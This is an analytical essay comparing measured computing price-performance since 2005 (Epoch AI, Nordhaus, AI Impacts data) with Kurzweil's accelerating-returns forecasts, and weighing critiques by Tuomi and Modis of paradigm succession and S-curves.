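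Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that GPUs can keep improving at the rates they measured, because several of the gains came from short-term solutions such as using numbers with fewer bits and joining chips together. Dally is more optimistic, but in his 2024 slides he expects only about another tenfold gain in efficiency from number formats, sparsity and moving data less. At one doubling a year, chips would reach that gain in a little over three years. He expects a further gain of 10 to 100 times from better-designed models, which would make AI cheaper to run without making the chips any faster.

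## Measured price-performance since 2005 against the accelerating-returns charts

Forecasts like Kurzweil's depend on computing speed per dollar, which kept growing exponentially after clock speeds stalled. Most measurements put its doubling time between 1.7 and 4.4 years, while on Kurzweil's 2001 curve the doubling time averages one year from 2005 to 2025. Over two decades, his curve gives a millionfold gain, compared with a gain of hundreds or thousands of times at the measured rates. The speed gains of Nvidia's data-center GPUs overstate how much cheaper computing has become, because their launch prices have risen about 15 percent a year.

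### From adding machines to server benchmarks

The economist William Nordhaus compiled one of the longest independent series, with prices and speeds for 253 devices, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). One unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. For early machines, Nordhaus used addition times. In 1909, for example, the manufacturer Burroughs reported that its calculator let a clerk add a column of figures six times as fast. For modern computers, he used benchmark programs, including SPEC. No single task suits both an adding machine and a server, so the series links many short comparisons.

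Nordhaus found that performance had improved between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times since manual computing, depending on the standard used, with a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. An earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing*, estimated that performance improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the war. From 1940 to 2002, computing power grew by close to 50 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years.

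Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They matched SPEC scores to the prices of processor chips, adjusted for inflation, and fitted a line that could change slope in 2005 and 2015:

log₁₀(price-performance) = b₀ + b₁ × year + b₂ × (years since 2005) + b₃ × (years since 2015).

The last two terms are zero before their starting dates. The slope is b₁ until 2005, b₁ + b₂ for the next decade, and b₁ + b₂ + b₃ after that, so a negative b₂ would mean that progress slowed when clock speeds stalled.

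Coyle and Hampton also fitted the same kind of line to performance alone, using two types of SPEC score. Speed scores measure how quickly a computer finishes one task, and rate scores measure how many tasks it completes in a given time. Growth in the speed scores slowed around 2005, but the rate scores, which benefit from extra cores, kept their old pace until about 2015. After taking GPUs and cloud computing into account, they concluded that the fall in the cost of computation had slowed since the mid-2010s but not earlier.

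The stall thus hurt people waiting for a single computation to finish about ten years before it hurt people buying computing in bulk. The SPEC results come mostly from high-end servers, though, so they may not describe home computers well.

### GPUs and AI chips

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, found an earlier and larger slowdown. Its *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) looked at the cheapest hardware for 32-bit arithmetic. Computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the preceding quarter century, but now took 10 to 16 years to do so. The doubling time had lengthened from 1.2 years to between three and five. As a check, the project's *Recent trend in the cost of computing* tracked hardware at the 95th percentile of price-performance and found a doubling time of 3.7 years. Neither series showed further slowing by 2017.

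In 2022 Epoch AI combined two older datasets to cover 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It left out earlier models, which programmers could not easily use for general calculations. Across the dataset, 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. The doubling time was 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month and 2.07 years for 26 models that AI researchers commonly used. Epoch AI suspected that this last group appeared to improve faster partly because laboratories had started buying better GPUs.

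Epoch AI also lists a 2019 estimate by Bergal for AI Impacts, which varied with the number format. Bergal found that GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic, every 3.0 years in 16-bit arithmetic, and every 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that multiply and add in one step. Epoch AI thought the fastest figure unreliable because it rested on nine data points. In Epoch AI's own data, the trends for 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic did not differ significantly.

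The chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) covers only GPUs that companies designed for machine learning or used to train large AI models. It divides their peak 32-bit speed by their purchase price in 2024 dollars. The data come from Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware*, which uses manufacturers' datasheets and release prices. Our World in Data warns that AI training now typically uses faster, less precise arithmetic, so the chart can understate the performance a buyer gets per dollar.

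In a 2026 study, Epoch AI instead measured how much computing the average dollar bought. It combined sales and price estimates for 24 AI chips from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, it divided the total performance of the chips sold by the total spent on them, so popular chips counted for more. Performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

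Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then about 100 percent a year, matching Kurzweil's yearly doubling, as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on the period studied, though it looks steadier over a longer span. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which again means a doubling about every 1.7 years.

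### Why the figures differ

Number format makes the largest difference to measured price-performance. At its 2025 price of $26,000, Nvidia's H100 delivers about 2.6 billion 32-bit operations a second per dollar, or 76 billion 8-bit operations. This roughly 30-fold difference, on the same chip at the same price, equals more than eight years of progress at Epoch AI's recent rate.

Epoch AI adjusts for precision by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so halving the bits and doubling the speed counts as no progress. By this measure, a GB300 provides 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. Without this adjustment, and with each chip running in its fastest format (4 bits for the GB300 and 8 for the H100), the advantage is 4.7 times.

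Whether 4-bit arithmetic should count fully toward price-performance depends on how well AI models run on it. SemiAnalysis' *TPU InferenceX Full Steam*, a 2026 comparison of AI chips, notes that 4-bit models lose some quality compared with 8-bit ones. In 8-bit tests, Google's chip delivered up to 50 percent more performance per dollar than Nvidia's. Nvidia's chips kept their lead in 4-bit arithmetic, for which Google's chip had no circuits.

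Comparing rental prices with purchase prices requires assuming a rental period. *Hardware and AI Timelines*, by AI Impacts, reports that Google rented out 180 trillion operations a second for $6.50 an hour in 2018. AI Impacts converted this to about one billion operations a second per dollar, which implies a total rent of some $170,000, or about three years of continuous use. Assuming 18 months instead would double the apparent price-performance. Rent also covers electricity and buildings, unlike a purchase price. AI Impacts estimated that cloud computing cost around a hundred times as much as other forms of computing in 2015.

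Price-performance also differs between the best chip and the average one. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e (a tensor processing unit, Google's own type of AI chip) had about 2.6 times the average price-performance of all chips sold in late 2025. But Google pays only what its manufacturing partners charge, while most buyers of AI chips also pay Nvidia's large profit margin. An outside customer would not have got the same price-performance as Google.

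Adjusting for inflation makes the least difference. American consumer prices rose by roughly 65 percent over the twenty years from 2005, so the adjustment adds less than one doubling to any of these series. Between 2023 and 2025, the H100's price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, which raised its performance per dollar by 15 percent, or 25 percent in constant dollars.

### Kurzweil's 11,200-fold gain

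In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil writes that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, when his previous book on the singularity appeared. His updated chart runs from 1939 to 2023 and shows the best price-performance achieved, in constant 2023 dollars. He presents the figure as a sign that the world has "kept on schedule for the Singularity".

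By Ray Kurzweil's own count, computing price-performance improved 11,200-fold in the 18 years after 2005. That is 13.5 doublings, or one every sixteen months, which matches the doubling time he gives in his book. The curve he published in 2001 rises about 220,000-fold over the same years, so the gain was about a twentieth of what he had predicted.

Even this figure includes changes in what the chart measures. According to Honigmann (2024), in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, a dollar bought about 12 million computations a second in 2005. In a TED talk that Singju Post transcribed, Kurzweil put the last machine on the chart, "a Google computer", at 130 billion. Dividing one by the other gives about 11,000. (Honigmann's own figure for 2024 is 48 billion, which would make the gain only 4,000-fold and probably refers to an earlier machine.)

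The Google computer is probably the TPU v5e of 2023, which performs 393 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At 130 billion operations a second per dollar, it would have cost about $3,000. Google did not sell TPUs at the time, so it had no purchase price. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated $4,730 from rental rates and other sources, with a range of $3,000 to $6,000. The end of Kurzweil's chart therefore seems to be based on a rental price or an estimate, and on 8-bit arithmetic for neural networks.

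Two gaming cards help separate these changes from ordinary progress. Nvidia's 8800 GTX, from late 2006, cost $599 and performed about 346 billion 32-bit operations a second. AMD's RX 7600 cost $270 in 2023 and, according to the LessWrong post, performs 21.4 trillion. The three steps below use 2023 dollars.

| Step | Gain in speed per dollar |
|---|---|
| From the chart's 2005 value to the 8800 GTX (2006) | About 32 times |
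| From the 8800 GTX to the RX 7600 (2023) | About 210 times |
| From the RX 7600 to the Google computer (2023) | About 1.6 times |
| All three | About 11,000 times |

The first step is mostly the switch from ordinary processors to GPUs. The switch was a real gain for graphics and neural networks, but it happened only once and did not help programs that cannot be split into parallel tasks. The second step compares GPUs with other GPUs and gives a doubling time of a little over two years, close to Epoch AI's result for 470 GPUs. Epoch AI and Kurzweil reached such different rates for the same years largely because Kurzweil's data start before the switch and Epoch AI's start after it.

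In the TED talk, Kurzweil added that Nvidia had just released a chip capable of half a trillion calculations a second per dollar, almost four times as many as the Google computer. This fits Nvidia's B200, which costs around $40,000 and performs 20,000 trillion operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic when half the weights are zero and can be skipped. In 8-bit arithmetic with no weights skipped, the B200 performs a quarter as many, or about 125 billion per dollar. If he meant the B200, nearly all of the fourfold gain came from counting operations differently.

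Kurzweil used the new chip to claim a 75-quadrillion-fold gain since 1939. He repeated the claim in a March 2025 talk, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), and added that the price of information technology falls by 50 percent a year. That rate would double price-performance every year, whereas the sixteen-month doubling time in his book implies an annual price fall of about 40 percent.

### Jurvetson's versions of the chart

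The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has published several updates of Kurzweil's chart besides the one Rodney Brooks criticized. The seven newest points in *Moore's Law over 120 Years* (steve.blog, 2016) are all Nvidia GPUs. In a comment on his first post of the chart, on steve.blog, Jurvetson placed a $1,200 Titan X, which performs 11 trillion operations a second, "perfectly on the line".

By Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 should have bought about 65 trillion operations a second in 2016. The Titan X provided 9 trillion, about a seventh of that. On the later versions of Jurvetson's chart, each mark on the vertical axis is 100 times the one below it, so a sevenfold shortfall takes up less than half the space between two marks, and a point several years behind the line can look close to it.

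A reader of the 2016 post also noticed that the chart's older points had shifted by about four years. Jurvetson found that he had stretched the image unevenly while enlarging it for a slide, and replaced it.

steve.blog's *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) added Nvidia's A100 and H100 and a chip that Tesla designed for neural networks. Jurvetson wrote that the computing $1,000 buys had doubled every year for 35 years. He also called the trend a double exponential, but 35 years of yearly doubling would be an ordinary exponential, with no acceleration since the late 1980s.

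Jurvetson's total for the whole chart rose from 10^19-fold in April 2023 to 10^21-fold in December 2024. Both figures are rounded, but actual chips did not become a hundred times cheaper in those twenty months. According to steve.blog's *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), the chart's highest point, at the top right, is a prediction of what a chip from the company Mythic might achieve in 2026 if made with a newer manufacturing process. It is plotted among measurements of machines that exist. Jurvetson had said in a 2023 comment that he had invested in Mythic's technology.

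Jurvetson chooses the best machine of each period and acknowledges that thousands of others lie below the line, including everything Intel had made in the previous 15 years. This is defensible for a forecast about AI, since nobody has to train a neural network on an Intel processor. But it means that the kind of computer on the line has changed every decade or so.

### Twenty years of growth

Kurzweil's curve rises from about 50 billion calculations a second per $1,000 in 2005 to 50 million billion in 2025, or about a millionfold. A constant doubling time of T years gives 2^(20/T). For 470 GPUs that is

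2^(20/2.46) = 2^8.13 ≈ 280,

and for the AI chips of 2023 to 2025 it is

2^(20/1.7) = 2^11.8 ≈ 3,500.

The second calculation extends a rate that Epoch AI measured over three years to a period almost seven times as long, so it is a generous hypothetical.

| Series | Doubling time | Gain over 20 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2001 curve | 1.0 year on average, and shrinking | 1,000,000 times |
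| Kurzweil's 2024 book | 1.33 years | 33,000 times |
| Epoch AI, AI chips bought in 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 3,500 times |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used in AI research | 2.07 years | 810 times |
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs | 2.46 years | 280 times |
| Epoch AI, best-value GPU of each month | 2.95 years | 110 times |
| AI Impacts, cheapest hardware in 2017 | 3.0 to 4.8 years | 18 to 100 times |

The prediction is therefore too high by a factor of about 300 against Epoch AI's fastest rate and about 3,700 against its rate for GPUs in general. Including the one-time switch from ordinary processors to GPUs would multiply the 280-fold gain by about 30, to roughly 9,000-fold. Even with this most favorable reading of the general GPU data, the prediction is too high by a factor of more than 100.

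### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil forecast in 2001 that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second in 2023, which was his estimate for a human brain. The table shows how close real chips have come. It uses 2025 prices or costs for the data-center chips and launch prices for the gaming cards. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $42,000 for the GB300, and the table assumes Nvidia's Rubin costs no more than that. All speeds are without sparsity.

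| Chip | Number format | Operations a second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 2 × 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 32-bit | 2.6 trillion | 7,800 times |
| AMD RX 7600 (2023) | 32-bit | 79 trillion | 250 times |
| Nvidia GB300 | 4-bit | 350 trillion | 56 times |
| Google TPU v6e, at Google's cost | 8-bit | 450 trillion | 44 times |
| Nvidia Rubin, if it cost $42,000 | 4-bit | 830 trillion | 24 times |
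| Nvidia RTX 5060 (2025) | 4-bit | 1,030 trillion | 19 times |

The cheapest arithmetic comes from a gaming card, the RTX 5060, which launched at $299. Nvidia rates it at 614 trillion 4-bit operations a second with sparsity, or half that without. Nvidia's Rubin GPU would have to sell for $1,750 to match a brain's computation per $1,000. By 2026, the accelerating-returns curve has risen to about 1.1 × 10^17 operations a second per $1,000, more than a hundred times what the RTX 5060 offers for the same money without sparsity.

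Kurzweil expected the simple calculations of a neural network to cost at least 100 times less than a Pentium's ordinary ones. Multiplying the RX 7600's 32-bit speed by 100 to allow for this gives 7,900 trillion operations a second per $1,000, which falls short of his target by a factor of only 2.5. With the same adjustment, the H100 falls short by a factor of 78.

The 100-fold discount is too generous, because a GPU's 32-bit operations already cost far less than a Pentium's. We also no longer need to guess at the discount, since companies now sell chips built for neural networks. The RTX 5060's 4-bit operations cost about a thirteenth as much as the RX 7600's 32-bit ones. The low-precision rows already include this saving, so multiplying them by 100 would count it twice. The fairest measure of the shortfall is therefore about 20-fold, not 250-fold or 2.5-fold.

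Closing a 19-fold gap takes 4.3 doublings. $1,000 would buy the computing power Kurzweil estimated for a human brain around 2033 if price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, or around 2036 if it doubles every 2.46 years. Both dates assume that chips keep improving at those rates without relying on ever smaller number formats. Because $1,000 in 2001 was worth about $1,800 in 2025, ignoring inflation makes the forecast look slightly worse than it was, but correcting for this moves the dates by only one or two years.

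The same data fit forecasts based on lower estimates of the brain's computing power. Moravec expected 100 trillion instructions a second for about $1,000 in the 2020s. The RX 7600 nearly reached that price-performance in 32-bit operations in 2023, and cheap cards have easily passed it at lower precision. His forecast was right if a GPU's simple operations count as instructions, and it did not require faster growth than the measured trends.

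In 2005 Kurzweil also made a milder forecast, that $1,000 would buy about 10^17 computations a second in the early 2030s. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces his 2045 date for the singularity partly to this prediction. The curve in the appendix of Kurzweil's book reaches that level by the end of 2025. The milder forecast is still possible, but price-performance would have to rise about a hundredfold between 2025 and 2032, or double roughly once a year.

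### Memory and chip prices

A chip's arithmetic is useful only if the computer has enough memory to hold the data. Kurzweil estimates that a brain has 100 trillion connections. Storing one 4-bit number for each would take 50,000 gigabytes, and the RTX 5060 graphics card has 8. Charts of operations per dollar leave out memory, so they may not show that a whole computer costs more when memory prices rise.

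Demand from AI can make memory scarcer for other buyers. Gwern.net's *'AI hardware' directory* lists Micron's 2025 announcement that it was leaving the consumer memory business and describes the move as favoring memory for AI.

If more expensive memory raises a computer's price by 25 percent while its speed stays the same, its price-performance falls by 20 percent. At a doubling time of 2.46 years, that cancels almost ten months of progress.

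For AI chips, by contrast, competition has pushed prices down. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* estimates that OpenAI got about 30 percent off its computing costs because it could threaten to switch to Google's chips, before it had used any of them. A discount like this improves price-performance without better technology. It can continue only until the seller's extra profit is gone, and a shortage can reverse it.

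### Exponential growth without acceleration

The data support the weakest form of the law of accelerating returns, that computing keeps getting cheaper. None of the series since 2005 shows price-performance levelling off for good, despite the clock-speed stall and the end of Dennard scaling.

Whether the data support the middle claim, that computing improves exponentially at its old rate, depends on which old rate is used. Kurzweil's curve for the twentieth century averages a doubling every 2.1 years. AI chips have improved faster than that, and GPUs in general almost as fast. But the doubling time on his curve had fallen to 1.2 years by 2000, and even the fast end of Epoch AI's range for 2023 to 2025 is 1.4 years. Nordhaus's average for 1940 to 2002, close to 50 percent a year, may be the best comparison because it does not come from Kurzweil's curve. Epoch AI's figure for AI chips is 49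 percent. The two studies measured different things, so the close match is partly luck, but it offers no evidence that growth has sped up.

This evidence contradicts the strongest claim, that price-performance improves at an ever-rising rate. The shortfall is hard to see on a smooth, century-long chart because it built up only in the last two decades.

*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* offers the best defense of accelerating returns. It argues that studies of recent years cover only one paradigm, such as GPUs, which naturally slows as it matures, and that growth speeds up only when a new paradigm takes over, so short-term measurements will always be too pessimistic. It put the current doubling time at 0.93 years and projected that price-performance would rise roughly a thousandfold by 2030, compared with about tenfold under ordinary exponential growth.

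This is a reasonable objection to Epoch AI's study of GPUs, but it does not show that the curve held. Kurzweil's own figures for 2005 to 2023 include the switch from ordinary processors to GPUs and then to specialized AI chips, and still show a doubling only every sixteen months. Since the post was written, price-performance has fallen further behind the curve. Between early 2023 and late 2025, Epoch AI's average rose 2.5-fold, while Kurzweil's curve rose more than eightfold. To reach a thousandfold by mid-2030, price-performance would now have to double about every six months, which would take a new technology far better than today's chips.

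## Whether a new computing technology took over

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular computing, probably made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat silicon chips in the 2010s. As of 2026, no company sells a nanotube processor. Silicon chips now have taller transistors, stacked memory and several pieces of silicon in one package, and GPUs do most of the computing for AI. In paradigm succession, a new computing technology takes over when the old one reaches its limit. These changes fit that description only if "new" is defined loosely.

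### Nanotubes since 2006

In a lecture, Kurzweil (2006) said that forecasters had first expected Moore's law to end in 2002, and that Intel now expected it to end in 2022. He thought the long warning would help, because the approaching end of a paradigm "creates research pressure to create the next paradigm". He also said that his 1999 proposal for three-dimensional molecular computing had been very controversial but had since become mainstream.

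In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann objected that believers in the singularity took for granted that nanotechnology could extend Moore's law, while the chip industry "wonders nervously" whether it could. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* criticizes Kurzweil for expecting obstacles to disappear because technology accelerates.

In 2013 a Stanford group built a simple computer from 178 carbon nanotube transistors, and in 2019 an MIT group built a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000. Intel's 8080 had fewer transistors than that in 1974, and its 8086 had more in 1978. If the count kept doubling every year, as it did from 2013 to 2019, nanotube chips would match the 336 billion transistors of Nvidia's Rubin in about 2044.

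The main difficulty is purity, because about a third of nanotubes grow in a form that conducts like a metal and never switches off. An ordinary design for a large chip could tolerate about one such tube in 100 million. The MIT group made its processor possible by finding a way to arrange circuits so that one in 10,000 was acceptable. A commercial chip would also have to compete with silicon on price from the start. Moore described this problem when he pointed to silicon's huge head start in research spending.

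Nordmann was therefore right about nanotubes, but pessimists about silicon were wrong. In a mailing-list post titled *Moore's Law hitting the wall in 10 years*, Finney (2002) passed on the EE Times headline "Bell tolls for CMOS, with successor nowhere in sight". CMOS, the standard type of silicon circuit, did not get a successor, but it is still in use 24 years later.

According to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil says he began studying rates of change because inventions often fail through bad timing. By that standard, his forecast was wrong if the replacement is still in the laboratory in 2026, even if nanotubes eventually succeed.

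### The third dimension in silicon

Kurzweil was more successful in predicting that computers would use the third dimension. His 2001 list of candidates included three-dimensional silicon chips, and manufacturers now make several kinds of stacked silicon.

| Development | What changed | Volume production from | Can it replace shrinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-shaped transistors | The gate covers three sides of the channel | 2012 | No |
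| Stacked flash memory | Storage cells sit in many layers | 2013 | Yes, for storage |
| Stacked working memory | Several memory chips sit on top of one another | Mid-2010s | Partly, at a higher cost |
| Chips joined in one package | Several pieces of silicon work as one processor | Late 2010s | Partly, at a higher cost |
| Extreme-ultraviolet printing | Light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers instead of 193 | 2019 | No |
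| Gate-all-around transistors | The gate surrounds the channel completely | 2022 | No |

Samsung was first with gate-all-around transistors, and TSMC and Intel followed in 2025. These transistors leak less current than fin-shaped ones because the gate surrounds the channel and controls it better. Extreme-ultraviolet light lets manufacturers print finer patterns. Both developments help silicon transistors shrink further, so they prolong the old paradigm rather than replace it.

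The history of extreme-ultraviolet printing suggests how long a new computing technology might take to replace the current one. Researchers first projected images with extreme-ultraviolet light in the mid-1980s, but manufacturers did not use it for mass production until about 2019, even though it replaced only one step in making a chip and customers were already waiting for the result.

Flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, fits Kurzweil's prediction best. By the early 2010s, flat flash cells had become so small that they held too few electrons to store data reliably. In 2013 Samsung started selling flash with 24 layers of larger cells. By late 2024, SK Hynix was mass-producing flash with more than 300 layers. Manufacturers now increase capacity mainly by adding layers, so the third dimension took over when shrinking the cells made them unreliable.

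One reason processors have not made the same change is cost. A flash manufacturer lays down many layers and then etches holes through all of them together, so each extra layer costs much less than a separate chip. A stack of twelve working-memory chips, by contrast, needs twelve chips' worth of silicon. Stacking them saves space and speeds up the flow of data but does not make each bit cheaper.

Heat is the other obstacle to stacking processors, since ten layers at full speed would produce ten times as much heat under the same area of cooler. Flash memory can stack hundreds of layers because nearly all its cells are idle at any moment. The brain computes in three dimensions on about 20 watts, while a single large GPU uses 1,000 or more. Stacked processors would therefore need far more efficient switches, which is one reason Kurzweil wanted molecular ones.

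### Is the GPU a new paradigm?

GPUs took over much of the world's computing just as ordinary processors stopped getting much faster, so they are an obvious candidate for the missing sixth paradigm. They also fit Kurzweil's description of how a successor arrives, because they already had a small market in video games, as transistors had in portable radios. When progress in ordinary processors slowed, money and researchers moved to GPUs.

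Kurzweil's list also supports a broad definition of a paradigm. His fourth paradigm is the separate transistor, and his fifth is the integrated circuit, which is made of transistors. Only the way of making and connecting the transistors changed. If that was enough for a new paradigm, moving from a few complex cores to thousands of simple arithmetic units might also be enough.

But many other improvements would then qualify as paradigms. Caches, pipelines and multicore chips all changed how processors worked and made them faster. If each is a paradigm, a new one arrives every few years, and somebody can credit any improvement in computing to one. The claim that a new paradigm always takes over would then mean only that computing improves for as long as it improves, which no evidence could contradict.

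GPUs are arguably another design on the same silicon, because they come from the same factories as other processors, use the same transistors and face the same limits on voltage and size. Kurzweil needed a sixth paradigm to explain what happens when those transistors can't shrink any further. GPUs use the transistors better, but they can't keep improving for long without better transistors or memory.

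This stricter definition also has a drawback, because it leaves fewer past paradigm changes to count. Relays are electromechanical, like the calculators before them, and integrated circuits use transistors. If only a new physical basis counts, computing has changed paradigm twice rather than four times, first from moving parts to vacuum tubes and then from tubes to transistors. Neither Kurzweil nor his critics can use the loose definition for the four past successes and the strict one for the single failure.

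A fair test would be whether a technology lets computing keep improving after the previous one reaches its physical limit. Integrated circuits pass, because separate transistors were limited by how many parts people could wire together by hand. Stacked flash passes the test for storage. GPUs pass in part, since they got around the limit on single-thread performance but not the limit on transistor size. They are best described as a major redesign within the fifth paradigm that delivered some of the gains Kurzweil had expected from the sixth.

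On this reading, Kurzweil's prediction that a new technology would take over in the 2010s failed, but this hurt his theory less than it might have, because silicon lasted longer than he expected and computing kept getting cheaper without a successor. The most important test of his theory will come when silicon stops improving.

### How much four handovers can prove

Even four successes out of four are weak evidence about the next one. Suppose that each handover had only a 70 percent chance of arriving in time. All four would still succeed with a probability of

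0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24,

or about one time in four. If computing has changed paradigm only twice, the probability rises to about one half. Kurzweil also drew the boundaries between paradigms after he knew how the story had gone. Had a handover failed in 1950, nobody would have drawn the chart.

The 49 machines on the chart do not make the sample much larger. They show that progress was fast within each paradigm, but most of them provide no evidence about transitions between paradigms. Kurzweil also calls them "famous" computers. Machines usually become famous because they work unusually well, so a collection of famous machines leaves out most of the expensive failures.

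Other evidence from before the stall supports him better. In 2011, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested six long-term datasets covering data storage and transmission as well as calculation, and found that doubling times had shrunk. Storage and transmission went through technological changes of their own, such as the switch from copper cable to optical fiber. Accelerating growth across all three fields is harder to dismiss as the result of selecting famous machines. But the researchers used data that others had published in 2006, so their result can't show whether the acceleration continued after the clock-speed stall.

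There is also an economic argument for further growth. Computing has to improve at the level of the chip, of the whole system and of the market, and success at each level helps the others. A chip contains huge numbers of identical parts, so engineers can double its capacity by shrinking one design. Companies then remove whatever slows down the rest of the computer. Finally, each new user shows the technology to others, so if n people have adopted it and each persuades others at a rate a, then

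dn/dt = an,

and adoption grows exponentially at first. Bigger markets pay for chip factories, whose cost has doubled about every four years. When one technology nears its limit, companies have both the money and a strong incentive to switch to another.

This explains why growth went on for so long and why it need not end when one technology does, but not why a replacement should be ready on time. Adoption also slows once most people have the technology, and manufacturers still have to pay for the factories.

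Supercomputers, which depend on many technologies besides chips, partly support this argument. The speed of the fastest machine grew about a trillionfold between 1965 and 2015, doubling every 1.3 years. Japan's K computer reached 10.5 million billion operations a second in November 2011, and the American machine El Capitan reached 1,742 million billion in November 2024. That is one doubling every 1.8 years, which is still exponential growth but slower than before.

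### Tuomi's objections to the data

Charts of computing also depend on what their makers measure and the dates they assign. Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), argued that none of the popular versions of Moore's law had ever been valid. He started with the memory chip Moore had used in 1975 to confirm his forecast of 65,000 components. The chip stored only 16,384 bits. Moore's chart put it at about 32,000 components, but his calculation treated it as having 64,000. Intel withdrew the chip after a few months.

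Later data were irregular as well. Tuomi found that the number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. If the number had doubled every eighteen months from 2,250 in 1971, the Pentium 4 of 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than the 42 million it had.

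A chart's maker also has to choose a year for each chip, and that choice can turn a crooked line into a straight one. For example, 16-kilobit memory chips were available in 1976, but shipments peaked in about 1983.

Tuomi's figures on price are the most relevant to Kurzweil, because he extrapolated price-performance. Economists adjust computer prices for quality by estimating what buyers pay for features such as a faster processor or more memory. By the early 1990s, their studies showed prices falling by 20 to 30 percent a year. At those rates, prices halve every 37 or 23 months, rather than every 18. (Tuomi gives 45 and 32 months, which are the doubling times of something that grows by 20 or 30 percent a year.)

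But one of Tuomi's sources, a study of desktop computers by Ernst Berndt and colleagues, shows the kind of acceleration that Kurzweil described.

| Years | Fall in quality-adjusted price per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 3.5 years |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 1.7 years |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 1.3 years |

Tuomi suggested that part of the late acceleration might come from easier consumer credit and generous funding for technology companies. He also cited the economist Ariel Pakes, who estimated that computer prices fell about 17 percent a year from 1995 to 2000. Economists studying nearly the same computers in the same years had also estimated a yearly fall of 41 percent. Over a decade, a yearly fall of 41 percent makes computers about 200 times cheaper, while one of 17 percent makes them only six times cheaper.

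Kurzweil's reply in 2003 relied on the cost of a transistor cycle, which had halved about every 13 months since 1968. The two men were measuring different things. A quality-adjusted price covers a whole computer, including its screen and disk, and reflects how much buyers value extra speed, so it hardly falls if they have little use for a processor that is twice as fast. Kurzweil's figure measures what the chip could do, whether or not anyone needs it.

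Kurzweil's kind of measure is more suitable for forecasting when machines will match the brain's computing power. Tuomi showed that growth was much less regular than people claimed and that there was no single law behind it, but he did not show that computing had stopped growing exponentially. His evidence is a good reason to distrust precise dates and a reason to distrust a curve fitted through 49 machines.

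### Modis and the ceiling on S-curves

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis agreed with Kurzweil that technologies replace one another along S-curves. But in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

His basic curve is the logistic function,

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, a sets the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint. Early on, it is almost identical to an exponential. If the curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13 percent of the ceiling, the gap is only 15 percent. Modis considered that the point at which people can first tell the two apart, and by then only about a sevenfold increase remains.

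This is a valid warning about exponential charts, but it also makes the ceiling very hard to predict. When Modis fitted an S-curve to the early part of a long record of world population, the ceiling was uncertain by as much as 75 percent either way. To forecast a ceiling for computing, he had to add assumptions about when growth would end.

Those assumptions turned out to be wrong. Modis expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to level off by the late 2020s at less than eight times the 2012 level. His latest data point, Intel's largest processor of 2012, had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 had 92 billion on one chip, about 30 times as many, though that chip includes a GPU, as most laptop processors now do. Modis also expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent of the population within ten years, but well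 over half of people there were soon online.

Modis was more successful with his claim that progress slows between one S-curve and the next. In *there will be no singularity extended* (2011), he wrote that "cascading S-curves involve slow-growth periods in between". Single-thread performance has grown slowly since 2003. Price-performance slowed only briefly, if at all, because GPUs were already improving when ordinary processors slowed down. Modis treats gaps as normal, whereas Kurzweil's theory requires each new technology to be improving already when the old one slows.

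Modis also tested acceleration with a list of 28 milestones since the Big Bang, the last of which was the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil had used the same list in his 2005 book. Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important, so shorter gaps between them meant faster change. An exponential fitted to the gaps predicted five more milestones, in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. An S-curve predicted the next one in 2033. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, reports that none of the five has appeared.

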